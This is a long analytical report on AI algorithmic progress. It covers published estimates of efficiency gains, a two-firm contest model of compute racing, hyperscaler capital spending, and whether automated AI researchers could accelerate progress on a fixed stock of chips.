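Recent estimates are higher than the standard one and vary more. The highest are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line to the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The compute required falls 16x a year on the median line, and 60x a year on an average weighted by the author's judgement of each level. At 60x a year, it halves every two months.

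| Estimate | Yearly gain | Method |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, with later data | 3x (1.5x to 64x) | Fitted formula |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3x (2x to 40x) | Fitted formula |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main result | 6x (2x to 50x) | Fitted formula |
| The same paper, direct observation | 10x (2x to 400x) | Lines on a graph |
| MIRI, 2023 to 2025 | 16x (median) or 60x (weighted) | Lines on a graph |
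| MIRI, expectation for the following year | 20x (2x to 200x) | Judgement |
| Ho, in his essay for Epoch AI | 10x (2x to 50x) | Judgement |

The ranges aren't all of the same kind. The two judgements have 80 per cent intervals, for instance, while the range for direct observation runs from the lowest result to the highest. Ho got 10x by looking across the published estimates and including post-training, and he says his answer might change from day to day. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, gives the published range as 3x to 60x.

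Scale dependence is most likely to inflate the 3x estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, because its data include the change from LSTMs to transformers and the rapid growth in compute that followed. The other fitted formulas also assume that better methods shift the curve without changing its slope, but they cover recent models, almost all of them transformers. Any inflation in those estimates would have to come from newer methods whose gains grow with compute, such as mixture of experts or reinforcement learning.

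MIRI's figures are less exposed to this error. Training a larger transformer doesn't reduce the compute that a transformer needs to reach a fixed level, so growth in compute can't by itself produce a falling line. At 16x a year, a level that first took 2×10²⁵ FLOP would take only 5×10²¹ after three years. Methods that work best in very large runs would help less at that size, so scale dependence should make the line flatten. The measured rate may therefore be correct for recent models but a poor guide to how much compute the same level will need later.

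Compute growth can still affect catch-up estimates through distillation, because a small model's published training compute omits the compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from. Catching up might therefore slow down if the largest training runs stopped growing. But Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

The method is also biased because MIRI follows only record-setting models. The record will fall as developers release more models, partly because the compute of some models is underestimated. Few models reach any one level, so one unusual model can change the slope a lot. Ho cites one level where the line implied progress of 30,000x a year. He also suspects that developers tune models for the tests used to compare them, but he would lower the estimates only slightly for that.

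His own 10x estimate has the same problems. He notes that the first version of the MIT paper implied only 2.23x a year, and that the two figures measure somewhat different things, because the MIT paper left out post-training and did not measure gains from data. He still finds "several times a year" plausible because different methods agree on it, but all of them rely on released models from a period of rapid compute growth, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

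The disagreement matters most for forecasts in which compute stops growing. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. In his simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. Acceleration occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. He takes these rates from existing studies of periods when compute was growing, although his model holds it fixed.

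## Whether competition drives compute spending

Forecasters' estimates of algorithmic progress come from years in which developers were buying more and more compute. Competition caused part of the measured progress only if it led developers to buy that compute.

### What counts as a race

A compute race is spending on compute that a firm or state would not undertake if its rivals were not spending. For a single firm,

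race spending = actual spending − spending if rivals spent nothing

where total demand, chip prices and methods are the same in both cases.

A firm with no rivals could still have good reasons to spend more on compute every year. Customers may be waiting for capacity. Chips may do more arithmetic for the same price, so purchases that used to lose money become profitable. The firm may also expect, based on scaling laws, that a larger training run will earn more than it costs. In a company's accounts, this spending can look the same as spending driven by competition.

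Competition can even reduce a firm's compute spending. If a firm's rivals spent nothing, their customers would need another supplier, and the firm might buy more chips to serve them. *Power Couple?* (2026), a formal model of AI growth and energy investment, finds that a dominant developer that keeps most of the profit has a stronger incentive to expand compute than competing developers do.

### A contest between two firms

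Suppose that two firms compete for a market worth $100 billion, and that each wins a share equal to its share of their combined spending on compute. If one firm spends x and its rival spends y, both in billions, the firm's profit is

profit = 100 · x / (x + y) − x

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the firm's most profitable spending:

x = 10 · √y − y

| Rival spends | Firm's best spending | Firm's share of the market | Firm's profit |
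|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $16 billion | 80% | $64 billion |
| $16 billion | $24 billion | 60% | $36 billion |
| $25 billion | $25 billion | 50% | $25 billion |
| $49 billion | $21 billion | 30% | $9 billion |
| $81 billion | $9 billion | 10% | $1 billion |

The firm spends more whenever its rival does, as long as the rival spends less than $25 billion, a quarter of the prize. In that range the firm is ahead and spends more to protect its lead. Above $25 billion, the firm is behind, and each extra billion would win back too little of the market to be worth spending, so it responds to further increases by cutting its own spending. The race is therefore most intense between firms of about the same size.

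When each firm spends $25 billion, neither gains by changing its spending alone. If both halved their spending, they would still split the market, and each would earn $37.5 billion instead of $25 billion. But a firm that halved its spending alone would earn only $20.8 billion. Total spending also rises with more rivals. Five equal firms would spend $16 billion each, or $80 billion together, compared with $50 billion for two firms.

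Suppose a firm without rivals earns revenue equal to ten times the square root of its spending on compute, with both measured in billions of dollars. Its most profitable choice is also to spend $25 billion and take in $50 billion, so nobody could tell from the accounts which firm had a rival. But if the rival stopped spending, the firm in the contest could win the whole market with a tiny amount, while the firm without rivals would still spend $25 billion.

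Higher expected demand can also increase spending by firms whose only motive is to beat their rivals. If both firms in the contest come to believe that the market is worth $200 billion, each doubles its spending to $50 billion.

### Spending before and after ChatGPT

Growth in training compute did not clearly change after the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, the usual starting date for an AI race. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024, and 4.4x a year from February 2022 onwards. The later estimate has a 90 per cent interval of 1.5x to 11.8x because it covers few models, so Epoch AI can't rule out an acceleration. Among models that ranked in the top ten for compute when they came out, growth slowed to 4.2x a year after about 2018.

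Individual models show much the same trend. The compute of OpenAI's largest run grew about 4.4x a year between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023. Growth was about 4x a year from GPT-4 to xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run, at an estimated 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

The supply of chips did change. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. The two records are compatible because, by Epoch AI's estimate, most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, and those developers use much of theirs for experiments and serving customers.

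Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, rose just as sharply. Voronoi puts the total for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $162 billion in 2022 and $448 billion in 2025. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* counts a different set of spending, leaving out Oracle and including equipment on finance leases. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet $200 billion, Microsoft $175 billion and Meta $150 billion.

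| Year | Companies | Capital spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Five | $162 billion | Actual |
| 2024 | Four, without Oracle | $251 billion | Actual, with finance leases |
| 2025 | Four, without Oracle | $416 billion | Actual, with finance leases |
| 2025 | Five | $448 billion | Actual |
| 2026 | Four, without Oracle | about $745 billion | Company plans, late 2026 |
| 2027 | Hyperscalers | $1,163 billion | Bank of America forecast |

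Between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the five companies' capital spending grew about 70 per cent a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate, grew about 23 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's analysis of their regulatory filings. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies have started to borrow, issuing $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24.

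These dollar figures overstate the growth in compute. Memory chips, land and power have become more expensive, as Mint reports in *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). Meta gave higher component prices as one reason for raising its 2026 budget. Amazon's total also includes its retail business.

AI developers, who rent much of their compute from these companies, have made commitments of their own. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's is tripling. Published totals for Anthropic's long-term contracts range from $518 billion to $901 billion because they come from different versions of its IPO filing and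 count conditional contracts differently. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic must pay about 80 per cent of the $518 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

### The reasons that executives and governments give

In public, executives mostly attribute their spending on compute to demand. In February 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was "investing to meet that demand" and that orders for its cloud service had doubled in a year, according to The Siasat Daily's *Sundar Pichai backs AI spending, calls it economic foundation* (2026). In April, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said the company had underestimated how much computing power it would need, as Financial Express reported in *Big Tech Earnings Report* (2026).

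Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, has come closest to arguing that spending too little is the greater risk. Lake (2026), in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*, quotes her as saying on 12 October that a company has to invest early because "by the time you need it, it's too late". A firm without rivals could say the same, but waiting is riskier when a rival can take customers in the meantime.

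Anthropic describes a race more directly in its October 2026 share prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also says the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. In the two-firm contest, a firm likewise loses money if it halves its spending and its rival does not.

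Whether executives attribute compute spending to demand or to rivals, their statements are weak evidence because they choose their words for investors. Citing demand reassures investors about a large bill, and citing a threat from rivals can help a company raise money.

Governments try to deny compute to rivals as well as build their own. United States export rules ban the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, although LaC News24 notes that they still allow remote access to computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between states, describes how an arms race might start once decision-makers focus on an adversary's relative AI power. In this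 model, each side then tries to expand its own supply of chips, electricity and skilled workers and to restrict the other's.

In the two-firm contest, limiting the rival to $4 billion lowers the leader's best level of spending from $25 billion to $16 billion. By this logic, export rules would lower American race spending if the companies buying the chips were competing mainly with China. But their nearest competitors are mostly one another. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

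### Customers as the explanation

Revenue has grown fast enough to justify heavy spending. Epoch AI puts the leading developers' revenue growth in 2026 at 3x to 4x a year. Google's cloud revenue grew 63 per cent year on year in the first quarter of 2026 and, according to the Israeli news site Ynet, 103 per cent in the third. The analyst Gil Luria told Fortune (2026) that the build-out was unprecedented but was happening alongside growth in demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even with record spending, the industry isn't buying enough compute to meet all of the demand.

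*What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs fell from 201 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent a year later. Tom's Hardware reports that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 to $2.08 between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic links the rise to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A company that has to order so early must guess future demand, so an order that looked like reckless racing in 2024 may look like good planning in 2026.

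Hyperscalers' capital spending has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue since 2021, according to Poleg's *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue*. This weakens the demand explanation for compute spending but doesn't refute it, because a company that expected revenue to arrive later would also spend this way.

Some of the demand that cloud companies report may also come from the race between AI developers. Anthropic has large contracts with Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, according to *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (Mint, 2026). Google's backlog of signed orders nearly doubled to over $460 billion in the first quarter of 2026. To the extent that such orders come from developers trying to outspend one another, the race drives spending even by cloud companies that build only for their customers.

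Meta's spending is the hardest to explain by customer demand. The company sells no cloud computing, yet in April 2026 it raised its spending plans to as much as $145 billion. Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that the company had no "very precise plan" for each product. An analyst quoted in the article attributes the companies' spending to the size of the potential payoff from leading in AI, which is a competitive motive. But Meta also credits AI with making its advertising more profitable, so it has a use for the chips that doesn't depend on leading in AI.

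### A trend older than the race

The compute used in training runs was growing 4x to 5x a year long before ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) reports that bigger budgets contributed more to that growth than cheaper chips did. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs has risen 2.4x a year since 2016.

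The simplest explanation is that developers kept paying for larger runs because these kept producing better models, and that they would have done so without a race. Competition could still have become a cause later. Costs that rise 2.4x a year multiply by about 190 in six years and by another 33 in the next four. A developer could fund the early growth from its research budget, but the later growth needs outside investors and long contracts, and rivalry may persuade those investors to pay. Epoch AI tentatively suggests a similar change in hardware, in which growth before 2018 was easy because experiments were small compared with the chips available, then slowed when runs above about 10²² FLOP began to need large dedicated clusters.

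AI companies were also competing before ChatGPT. At OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, training runs for the top models grew roughly 5x to 7x a year both before and after its release. Steady competition could therefore explain the steady growth. But the data make it hard to argue that competition since late 2022 has made training runs grow faster than before.

Compute can raise measured algorithmic progress in two ways, and the timing matters differently for each. Gains that grow with the size of a training run depend on the largest runs, whose growth rate has not visibly changed. The search for new methods depends on compute for experiments, which the surge in chip purchases since 2023 could have greatly increased.

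### Better algorithms as a cause of spending

The reverse effect that Epoch AI describes, in which better methods raise spending on compute, occurs in the earlier example for the firm without rivals but not for the two competing firms. Suppose a new algorithm makes every chip twice as useful. The firm without rivals now earns ten times the square root of twice its spending, and does best to double that spending from $25 billion to $50 billion. In the contest, if both firms have the algorithm, their market shares don't change and each still spends $25 billion. If only one has it, both spend about $22 billion, because the firm without it has less to gain by competing.

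An algorithm that everyone shares therefore raises spending that serves customers but leaves pure race spending unchanged, unless it also enlarges the market. It probably does enlarge the market, since better models can do more kinds of work. The example also assumes that customers respond strongly to better or cheaper service. If revenue grew only with the fourth root of effective compute, the same algorithm would raise the first firm's spending by about 26 per cent.

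Recent prices and sales fit the strong response. Axios reports that compute costs are falling but usage is growing even faster, so total spending keeps rising. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that one new model in September 2026 cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent and another cut typical costs by about 25 per cent, both partly through greater efficiency, while customers still wanted more than the company could supply. But the models were also improving, so the sales figures can't separate the effect of lower prices from that of better answers.

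If better methods lead developers to do much larger training runs, those runs also add to measured progress, because they increase the gain from any method that improves with scale. Rivals may well buy more chips at the same time because they read the same papers, which would look like a race.

### Whether racing wastes compute

In the contest, the two firms together gain nothing from their spending, because each would keep its half of the market if both cut back equally, even to a very small amount. But the chips train models and run experiments that customers and researchers may value, so spending that loses money for shareholders may still help AI progress.

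Repeated research is a more direct kind of waste. Developers keep their methods secret to protect a lead, as Anthropic did with parts of METR's report. A laboratory that can't see its rivals' results has to run many of the same experiments, including failed ones that nobody published.

Suppose that five laboratories have equal research compute, and that a share d of each one's experiments is the same in all five. Together they learn as much as

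5 · (1 − d) + d = 5 − 4d

laboratories that never repeat one another's work. If d is one-half, the five do the work of three, and 40 per cent of their compute produces nothing new. Say that racing doubles the five laboratories' research compute, and that without a race they would have shared everything. The useful compute then rises only 1.2x. In Tadepalli's formula, where progress grows as research compute to the power 0.45, discovery speeds up by 9 per cent instead of the 37 per cent that a full doubling would give.

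This comparison overstates the waste caused by the race, because companies that weren't racing would still keep some secrets. Some repetition is also useful as a check, particularly when a method works in one company's training set-up but not in another's. Rivals can also copy each other, which spreads results without repeating the experiments behind them. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint thinks they probably include other AI laboratories that train on Claude's answers. Nobody appears to have measured d, so the size of the waste is unknown.

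### What would reveal the race's share

To estimate how much compute spending the race causes, a researcher needs an event that changes one company's compute for reasons unrelated to demand, chip prices or methods. The size of any response by its rivals would then measure the effect of the race. The release of ChatGPT doesn't qualify because every company learned from it both that a rival was ahead and that customers would pay.

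A late delivery of chips, a refused grid connection or a failed funding round would be a better test, and a delay for safety reasons might be too. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had postponed training a powerful model over security concerns. The delay presumably hurt Anthropic's position without revealing anything about the market. A researcher would still need to know what Anthropic's rivals planned before and after the delay, and companies rarely publish their plans for individual training runs.

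In the contest model, whether a firm spends more or less when a rival loses compute depends on which of them is ahead. The leader can spend less when a trailing firm loses compute, but a distant follower has a reason to spend more when the leader loses compute. These responses could cancel out in an average over all rivals, which would then show no response even if firms are racing.

Comparing companies is easier but less conclusive. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft sharply increased their AI-related capital spending from 2023, and calls this the opening of an infrastructure race. Apple, which competes with several of them, made no comparable increase. This shows that a rich company can stay out of the race, but Apple also has no cloud business that needs the chips. The study identifies when spending rose but doesn't separate the effect of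 rivalry from that of demand, and nobody appears to have published an estimate that does.

The fitted curves for LSTMs and transformers give some idea of how much racing could matter. When compute grows 4.1x a year, the transformer's measured gain grows about 1.59x a year. If training runs would have grown only 3x a year without a race, the gain would have grown 1.43x a year. Racing would then have added about 11 per cent a year to measured progress through larger runs, plus whatever it added through experiments.

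## What the link does to forecasts and to limits on compute

If racing adds to measured algorithmic progress by speeding up compute growth, slower compute growth should reduce that progress. The size of the reduction depends on why algorithms have been improving, so a forecast has to separate the causes.

### One equation for both trends

Growth rates add up when they are expressed as logarithms. Let c be the yearly growth of training compute and e the yearly growth of experiment compute. Then

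growth of effective compute = c + (s · c + x · e + r)

The bracket contains algorithmic growth. The term s · c is the part that depends on the size of training runs, where s measures how fast the gain over the reference method rises as runs get larger. The term x · e is the part that depends on experiment compute, where x measures how strongly discovery responds to it. The remainder, r, covers everything else, such as more researchers, purchased training data and ideas that need almost no compute.

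For the transformer measured against the LSTM, s is 0.328, so the gain grows about 1.6x a year when training compute grows 4.1x a year. If compute growth falls to 2x a year, the gain grows only about 1.26x a year (2^0.328). A forecaster who lowered compute growth to 2x but kept the gain's growth at 1.6x would overstate effective compute by a factor of 3.3 after five years.

The usual estimate of 3x a year for algorithms includes other improvements as well. Suppose that larger runs account for 1.59x of it and something else for the remaining 1.89x. Whether that something else depends on compute makes a large difference when training and experiment compute both slow from 4.1x to 2x a year:

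| Source of the 3x a year | Algorithmic growth after the slowdown | Growth of effective compute | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither larger runs nor experiments | 3x | 6x | 7,800x |
| Larger runs (1.59x) and other causes (1.89x) | 2.4x | 4.7x | 2,400x |
| Larger runs (1.59x) and experiment compute (1.89x) | 1.7x | 3.4x | 475x |

The forecasts in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 16, although they match on everything that has happened so far. If developers slowed only their final training runs and kept expanding their experiments at 4.1x a year, the bottom row would equal the middle one.

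### When multiplying counts the same growth twice

Effective compute is useful to a forecaster only if they can convert it into performance using the scaling curve of the method the gain was measured against.

If training compute grows 4.1x in a year and developers keep the same transformer, reducible loss falls 12 per cent on the transformer's own curve, which has an exponent of 0.089. A forecaster can also correctly calculate this fall in LSTM terms. The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows 1.59x, so effective compute grows 4.1 × 1.59, or 6.5x. On the LSTM's flatter curve, which has an exponent of 0.067, this also lowers the loss by 12 per cent.

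Putting the 6.5x into the transformer's curve is a mistake, because that steeper curve already contains the advantage that the 1.59x describes. The result is a 15 per cent fall in loss, and over ten years this error would overstate effective compute about 100-fold. A forecaster could easily make it by taking a rate of algorithmic progress from data that go back to the LSTM, multiplying it by compute growth, and then using current models to estimate the effect of each tenfold increase in effective compute.

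Multiplying compute growth by the algorithmic gain is correct when the gain compares two methods at the same compute, such as last year's recipe and this year's at the size of this year's run. It also causes little error when both factors come from a single fitted formula and both trends continue. Whitfill's correction to the standard estimate shows that the formula can attribute some algorithmic progress to compute, or the reverse. This overstates one trend and understates the other, and the two errors cancel when the forecaster adds the trends together, but only until one trend changes.

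Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) makes a typical forecast, multiplying the growth in training compute by the rate of algorithmic progress. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 3x a year for algorithms and raises it to 4.5x, because a measure based on loss misses much of the benefit of reinforcement learning and better data. It expects training compute to grow 3.5x a year, which gives a combined rate of about 16x a year. Some algorithmic improvements help more as training compute grows, which the paper notes in a footnote but leaves out of its calculation.

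Double counting is a smaller risk for the essay's 4.5x than it might seem, because the figure is a rough judgement about the previous two years, when every leading model was a transformer. The essay guesses that progress in loss alone had recently been somewhat slower than 3x a year, partly because developers had turned to reinforcement learning and data. The scale-dependence argument also predicts a slower rate once the period measured excludes the switch from LSTMs.

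### A forecast in which algorithms follow compute

Whitfill and colleagues put the dependence at the centre of their forecast, published in November 2025. They forecast the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Their model has two equations. The time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, with A for algorithmic efficiency and C for training compute:

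Y = F(A · C)

Algorithmic efficiency improves at a rate that depends on experiment compute E and on how much researchers have already found:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Economists have long used equations of this kind to describe research. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find, so a constant amount of experiment compute produces slower and slower growth. For A to grow at a steady rate, E has to keep growing, and the two growth rates settle into a fixed ratio:

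growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E

In the notation of the combined equation, x is λ/β while s and r are zero. If a 1 per cent increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ per cent, then

growth of Y = γ · (growth of C + (λ/β) · growth of E)

Training and experiment compute have probably grown at similar rates, so growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in total research compute, and halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth.

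The paper estimates γ at 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, the time horizon doubles about every seven months if compute grows 4x a year, which matches the trend METR measured from 2019 to 2025. If compute grows 2x a year, the doubling time is about 14 months.

Proportionality requires γ to stay constant. This was tested on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each built with nearly the same methods at several sizes. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for both families. After each family was given its own starting level on each benchmark, a single shared slope explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation. This rose to 95 per cent after a correction for the Llama models, which were all trained on the same text regardless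 of size.

This support is modest because the authors inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, the line flattens somewhat at the top, and they don't regard two families as decisive. The equal slopes suggest that the difference between Meta's and Alibaba's methods had about the same effect at every size. But both families are transformers, so the test could not have detected a change like the one from the LSTM to the transformer.

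The forecast uses a reconstruction of OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, extended to 2030 with the company's own spending projections, as reported by The Information. Compute growth stays near its historical trend until about 2028 and then slows. The model's forecasts are therefore later than a simple extension of the METR trend. In the model's forecast, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, they reach it seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

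The paper also varies two of its assumptions. If γ falls as compute grows, as the flattening line suggests it may, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability rises from two years to seven. If human researchers are added to the second equation, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. That result assumes that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year. A company that cut its compute budget would probably hire fewer people too, which would bring the figure back towards 50 per cent.

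The model's most important assumption is that experiment compute is the only input to research. The second equation has no term for labour, so AI systems that could do the work of thousands of researchers would not affect it. The model therefore rules out by assumption what the authors call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. The authors say their forecast holds only if compute is the main bottleneck, or until such an acceleration begins. The available estimates of how easily research labour can substitute for compute don't settle whether compute is the main bottleneck.

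The forecast also relies on time horizons and compute continuing to grow in the same ratio as before 2025. If time horizons grew faster without faster growth in compute, the projected delays would be too long.

### How soon a slowdown would show

Forecasts also disagree about timing. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress adjusts at once, since in their model it would settle at a new rate within months. Redwood Research expects compute growth to slow by around 2029, because investors run short of money or chip factories run short of capacity, and guesses that AI progress would slow two or three years later. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE treat experiment compute as one of several research inputs, which implies that algorithmic progress responds less than proportionally to changes in compute.

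The lag could make early evidence from a compute slowdown misleading. If compute growth fell in 2029 and progress continued at its old pace until 2031, observers would wrongly conclude that algorithms don't depend on compute. Compute growth could also slow sooner than either forecast assumes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report in The Economist that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

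### Automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips

Under the second equation above, if compute stops growing, algorithms keep improving, but ever more slowly. If β is 1 and progress starts at 3x a year, research on the same chips multiplies efficiency by about 6.5 in five years, compared with 243 if progress stayed at 3x a year.

Automated researchers could change this, because they get better as the algorithms do. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, model the loop. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems do more research, and more research produces better algorithms. They call the result a self-sustaining acceleration if the growth rate of algorithms rises while chips and human staff stay fixed. This happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

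(algorithmic progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

If the product is below 1, AI systems still speed up research, but each round of improvement adds less than the one before, and progress slows.

They take the first quantity to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3x a year. For the third, they measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 per unit of the natural logarithm, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. The second quantity then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

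They estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent a point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI tools made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that a later Claude model makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9 per cent a point. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would be between 2 and 4 per cent a point.

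So the loop seems too weak for now. However, the threshold depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is the number that scale dependence makes hardest to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, including two that they take from Gundlach and colleagues. Putting each into their condition, and leaving the other values alone, gives very different thresholds:

| Algorithmic progress | Basis | Progress per unit of research effort | Productivity gain needed per index point |
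|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year | Pretraining, small runs | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2.5x a year | Pretraining, frontier runs | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3x a year | Pretraining, the standard estimate | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 10x a year | All methods, Ho's judgement | 2.10 | 0.07 |

The fourfold productivity gain would put Anthropic slightly past the threshold if algorithms improved 10x a year, but far short of it if they improved 1.5x. The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that effort is now growing much faster than 3x a year. If effort grew 5x a year and algorithms still improved 3x, the threshold would rise from 0.15 to 0.23.

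### Why fixed compute may slow progress, or leave gains untapped

With chips fixed, s · c contributes no growth. The 1.5x row is therefore a better guide to this case than the 2.5x row, although a frontier laboratory would still have far more compute than the small runs behind the 1.5x figure used. Scale dependence also makes the value of 6.5 less reliable, because Cunningham and colleagues measured how capability responds to compute and assumed that it responds to algorithms in the same way. They acknowledge that this assumption fails if the best algorithms need larger runs.

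Their appendix illustrates an extreme version with the formula

capability = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. Automated researchers could then make enormous theoretical advances without producing a better model, until somebody bought more chips. Doubling T to 200 would quadruple capability to 40,000.

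The appendix also gives the main counterargument, which is that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were planning large runs. A laboratory with growing compute has little reason to look for an algorithm that makes the most of 10²⁵ FLOP when it will soon be using 10²⁷. If compute were fixed, the incentive would change, and automated researchers might keep finding methods that make better use of runs of the same size. Economists call this effect of incentives on innovation directed technical change. Academic groups already look for methods suited to limited compute to some extent, and strict data filtering is one method that helps small runs most.

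Forethought reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms useful, past progress is a poor guide to how much remains to be found at the current level. There could be less left than the trend suggests, or much more. Forethought adds that an automated search at 10³² FLOP might find many methods that were useless at 10²⁷, so a software explosion that begins after a long build-out of chips could go further than one that begins now.

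Nobody has tested either argument directly. Cunningham and colleagues write that the MIT experiments show conclusively that progress has favoured large scale, but the experiments don't justify so strong a claim, because the frontier figures extrapolate far beyond the measured runs. There is even less evidence for the claim about untapped gains. The two arguments do establish that a slow historical rate at fixed compute, such as the 1.57x a year from the experiment with yearly recipes and data sets, may reflect how little effort the leading laboratories put into runs of a fixed size.

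An acceleration could also happen but be brief. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI systems can improve only one. Making that step ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to that step can make training more than twice as efficient. Some components also have natural limits. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

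METR has some evidence that current systems run out of easy improvements quickly. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of nanoGPT. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors were still finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each additional 1 per cent of speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, and newer systems may do better.

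If AI systems kept improving, the number of chips would not stay fixed for long, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. This loop adds to the one that runs through algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues expect the revenue loop to be slower, but the two together could pass the threshold even if neither does alone. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call their calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

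### Caps on the size of training runs

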